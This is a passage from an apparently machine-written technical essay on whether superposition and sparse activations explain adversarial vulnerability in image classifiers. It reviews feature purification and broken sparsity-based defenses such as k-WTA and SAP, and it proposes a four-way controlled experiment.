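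With learned front ends, researchers can train the classifier on the sparse code itself. But the atoms in their dictionaries still overlap heavily, and neither a top-T rule nor the locally competitive algorithm reduces this overlap.

Networks trained with a sparse rule from the start, such as k-WTA networks, could in principle learn directions that overlap less, depending on what the rule rewards during training.

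### Rare features and few active units

Toy networks use more superposition when features are rarer because interference between features falls faster than the benefit of storing another one. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. Storing an additional feature helps whenever it is present, with probability p, but it interferes with another particular feature only when both are present, with probability p². The ratio of harm to benefit is therefore proportional to p. At p = 0.5, the other feature is present in half of the new feature's appearances, but at p = 0.01 it is present in only one in a hundred.

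Elhage and colleagues think this explains why superposition would be so useful to language models. These models represent people who are probably mentioned less than once in a million tokens, and giving each of them a separate dimension would be wasteful.

In the experiment by Gorton and Lewis, lower feature density, meaning that each feature appeared in fewer inputs, led to more vulnerability. This is not evidence that sparse activations make networks fragile, because a top-k rule limits how many units are active and does not change how often features appear in the inputs. For example, keeping only 10% of a layer's units does not change how many photographs contain a dog.

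A top-k rule might still affect superposition indirectly, because the next layer would receive inputs with few active units. Units that are rarely active together rarely interfere during training, so training may put less pressure on the next layer to keep its directions apart. If the toy models are a guide, sparse activations could then increase superposition in later layers. This is speculative, but it makes even the sign of the effect uncertain.

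### Training a network to use less superposition

Sparsity can reduce superposition if a suitable training penalty encourages it. Elhage and colleagues report that adding an ℓ1 penalty on the hidden activations, which grows with the sum of their magnitudes, removes superposition from their toy networks. In the example with two units, a feature at 60 degrees stored at strength 1 has the values 0.50 and 0.87, which sum to 1.37. A feature of the same strength that uses only one unit has a sum of 1.00. The penalty therefore favours giving each feature its own unit and dropping features whose benefit is smaller than the penalty they add.

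Reducing superposition raises the loss because the network stores fewer features. Elhage and colleagues expect that removing superposition from a real network would greatly reduce its performance. They think a small reduction should barely affect the loss, because a network trained to minimize its loss already has the most useful amount of superposition, and the loss changes little near its minimum.

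A top-k rule does not penalize spreading a feature over many units, provided that those units are among the k largest. The widest layers in Xiao and colleagues' k-WTA networks keep thousands of values, which leaves plenty of room for features to share units. The rule limits how many units are active at once, but different inputs can use different combinations of the same units, and there are far more combinations than units.

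Adding more units while keeping few of them active might work better. Elhage and colleagues argue this for mixture-of-experts models, which divide their units into blocks and run only a few blocks for each input. Such a model can have many more units for the same amount of computation, which reduces the need for features to share units. They predict that these models will have less superposition, but they don't measure it. By contrast, k-WTA, which Xiao and colleagues proposed as a drop-in replacement for the ReLU, adds no units.

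Results on dropout also suggest that a network can have fewer effective features without becoming more robust. Bereska and colleagues found that training with more dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to 50% in small networks. Dhillon and colleagues, who designed SAP, had found that dropout gave image classifiers little robustness. The comparison is weak evidence because the two studies used very different networks and tasks.

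### Feature purification

Networks trained on sparse data can also be fragile even without superposition. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) traces some adversarial examples to "small dense mixtures" that build up in the weights of hidden neurons during ordinary training. In the paper's theoretical model, each input combines a few features from a large set. A neuron learns to respond mainly to one feature, but its weights also pick up small amounts of many others.

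Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its main feature and 0.02 on each of 1,000 other features, all orthogonal. An ordinary input might contain ten of the other features at strength 1, with random signs. Their combined effect would typically be about 0.06, which a threshold can easily filter out. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.05 in the harmful direction can shift the neuron by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1.0 through the other features, but by only 0.05 through the main one.

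The mixtures do little damage on ordinary inputs, so removing them does little to reduce the loss in ordinary training. Allen-Zhu and Li prove for a two-layer ReLU network that training on clean data can leave it vulnerable, whereas adversarial training removes enough of the mixtures to make it robust to perturbations of the same size. They call this removal "feature purification" and illustrate it with experiments on CIFAR-10.

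Unlike the superposition hypothesis, this account doesn't require more features than dimensions. A network with enough neurons to give every feature its own can still learn impure weights. In both accounts, the attack adds up many small unwanted contributions. Purification might also explain how adversarial training can increase the number of effective features in a wide network and still make it more robust. Purer weights could let the network represent more features with less interference. Bereska and colleagues did not test this explanation.

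If Allen-Zhu and Li are right, a top-k rule acts too late to remove the mixture, which is in the weights that produce a neuron's value. The rule selects winners only after the network has calculated that value, so a winning neuron's output is still contaminated. In the example, an attacker could also use the shift of 1.0 to push a losing neuron into the top k.

### What the broken defenses count against

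The successful attacks are direct evidence against the third step of the argument, at least for the designs researchers have tested. SAP and k-WTA networks lost nearly all their accuracy under suitable attacks, and MeanSparse lost its reported gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Sparse activations did not provide the promised protection in these defenses, regardless of how much superposition remained.

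The same results do not refute the claim that interference causes adversarial examples. Refuting it would require a defense that substantially reduced interference and still failed. SAP and MeanSparse could not reduce the overlaps between features in the networks they were added to. Xiao and colleagues reported k-WTA's accuracy under attack and the shape of its loss, but did not compare its feature overlaps with those in an ordinary network.

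If a failed defense never counts against the interference hypothesis because it may not have reduced superposition, the hypothesis needs other tests that it could fail. The experiments on vision transformers and adversarial training are such tests, and their results are mixed. Less overlap in the last layer did not improve robustness, and some networks became more robust while their measured superposition increased.

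The certified sparse-coding classifier of Sulam and colleagues comes closest to combining the relevant measurements, because its robustness certificate uses a bound calculated from the overlaps between atoms. But the experiment did not vary the overlaps while holding the number of active atoms fixed, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

### A fair test

A fair test would vary overlap and activation sparsity separately, using four versions of the same network:

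| | Usual overlaps | Reduced overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of units active | Ordinary network | More robust if interference matters |
| Few units active | More robust if sparse activity matters | Most robust if both matter |

The task used by Stevinson and colleagues is a good starting point because its features and correct labels are known. Researchers could penalize overlaps during training and, separately, add a top-k rule to the hidden layer. Keeping the number of classes and hidden units fixed would avoid changing the difficulty of the task. Overlaps can't all reach zero when there are more classes than units, but the penalty could still spread them more evenly or protect particular classes.

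In an image classifier the true features are unknown, so researchers would have to estimate them with SAEs. They should train several SAEs of different sizes and report both the number of features and the overlaps between their directions, since either can change without the other. They should also measure features on attacked images, because an average over only clean images would miss the combinations of features that the attack uses. Gorton and Lewis found that PGD raised the average number of active SAE features in the last stage of ResNet-18 from 126 to 351.

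Each of the four versions would need attacks suited to it. Ordinary PGD would make the top-k networks look robust even if they were not, so the attacker should also use a smoothed loss estimated from finite differences and transfer adversarial examples from the versions without the rule. The networks should have similar clean accuracy, or the study should at least report how accuracy changes across a range of perturbation budgets.

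The researchers should also record how close each input is to a point where units switch on or off. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied a few activations that are far larger than the rest and tend to keep inputs away from such points. Setting the four largest to zero in a small vision transformer reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 39.84% to 21.88%, while zeroing four random activations left it at 38.75%. They did not measure superposition, but their result suggests that an intervention can change robustness by moving inputs closer to these switching points. In a top-k network, the corresponding quantity is the gap between the smallest activation kept and the largest one dropped. If that gap also differed between the networks, the researchers could not attribute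 a difference in robustness to overlap alone.
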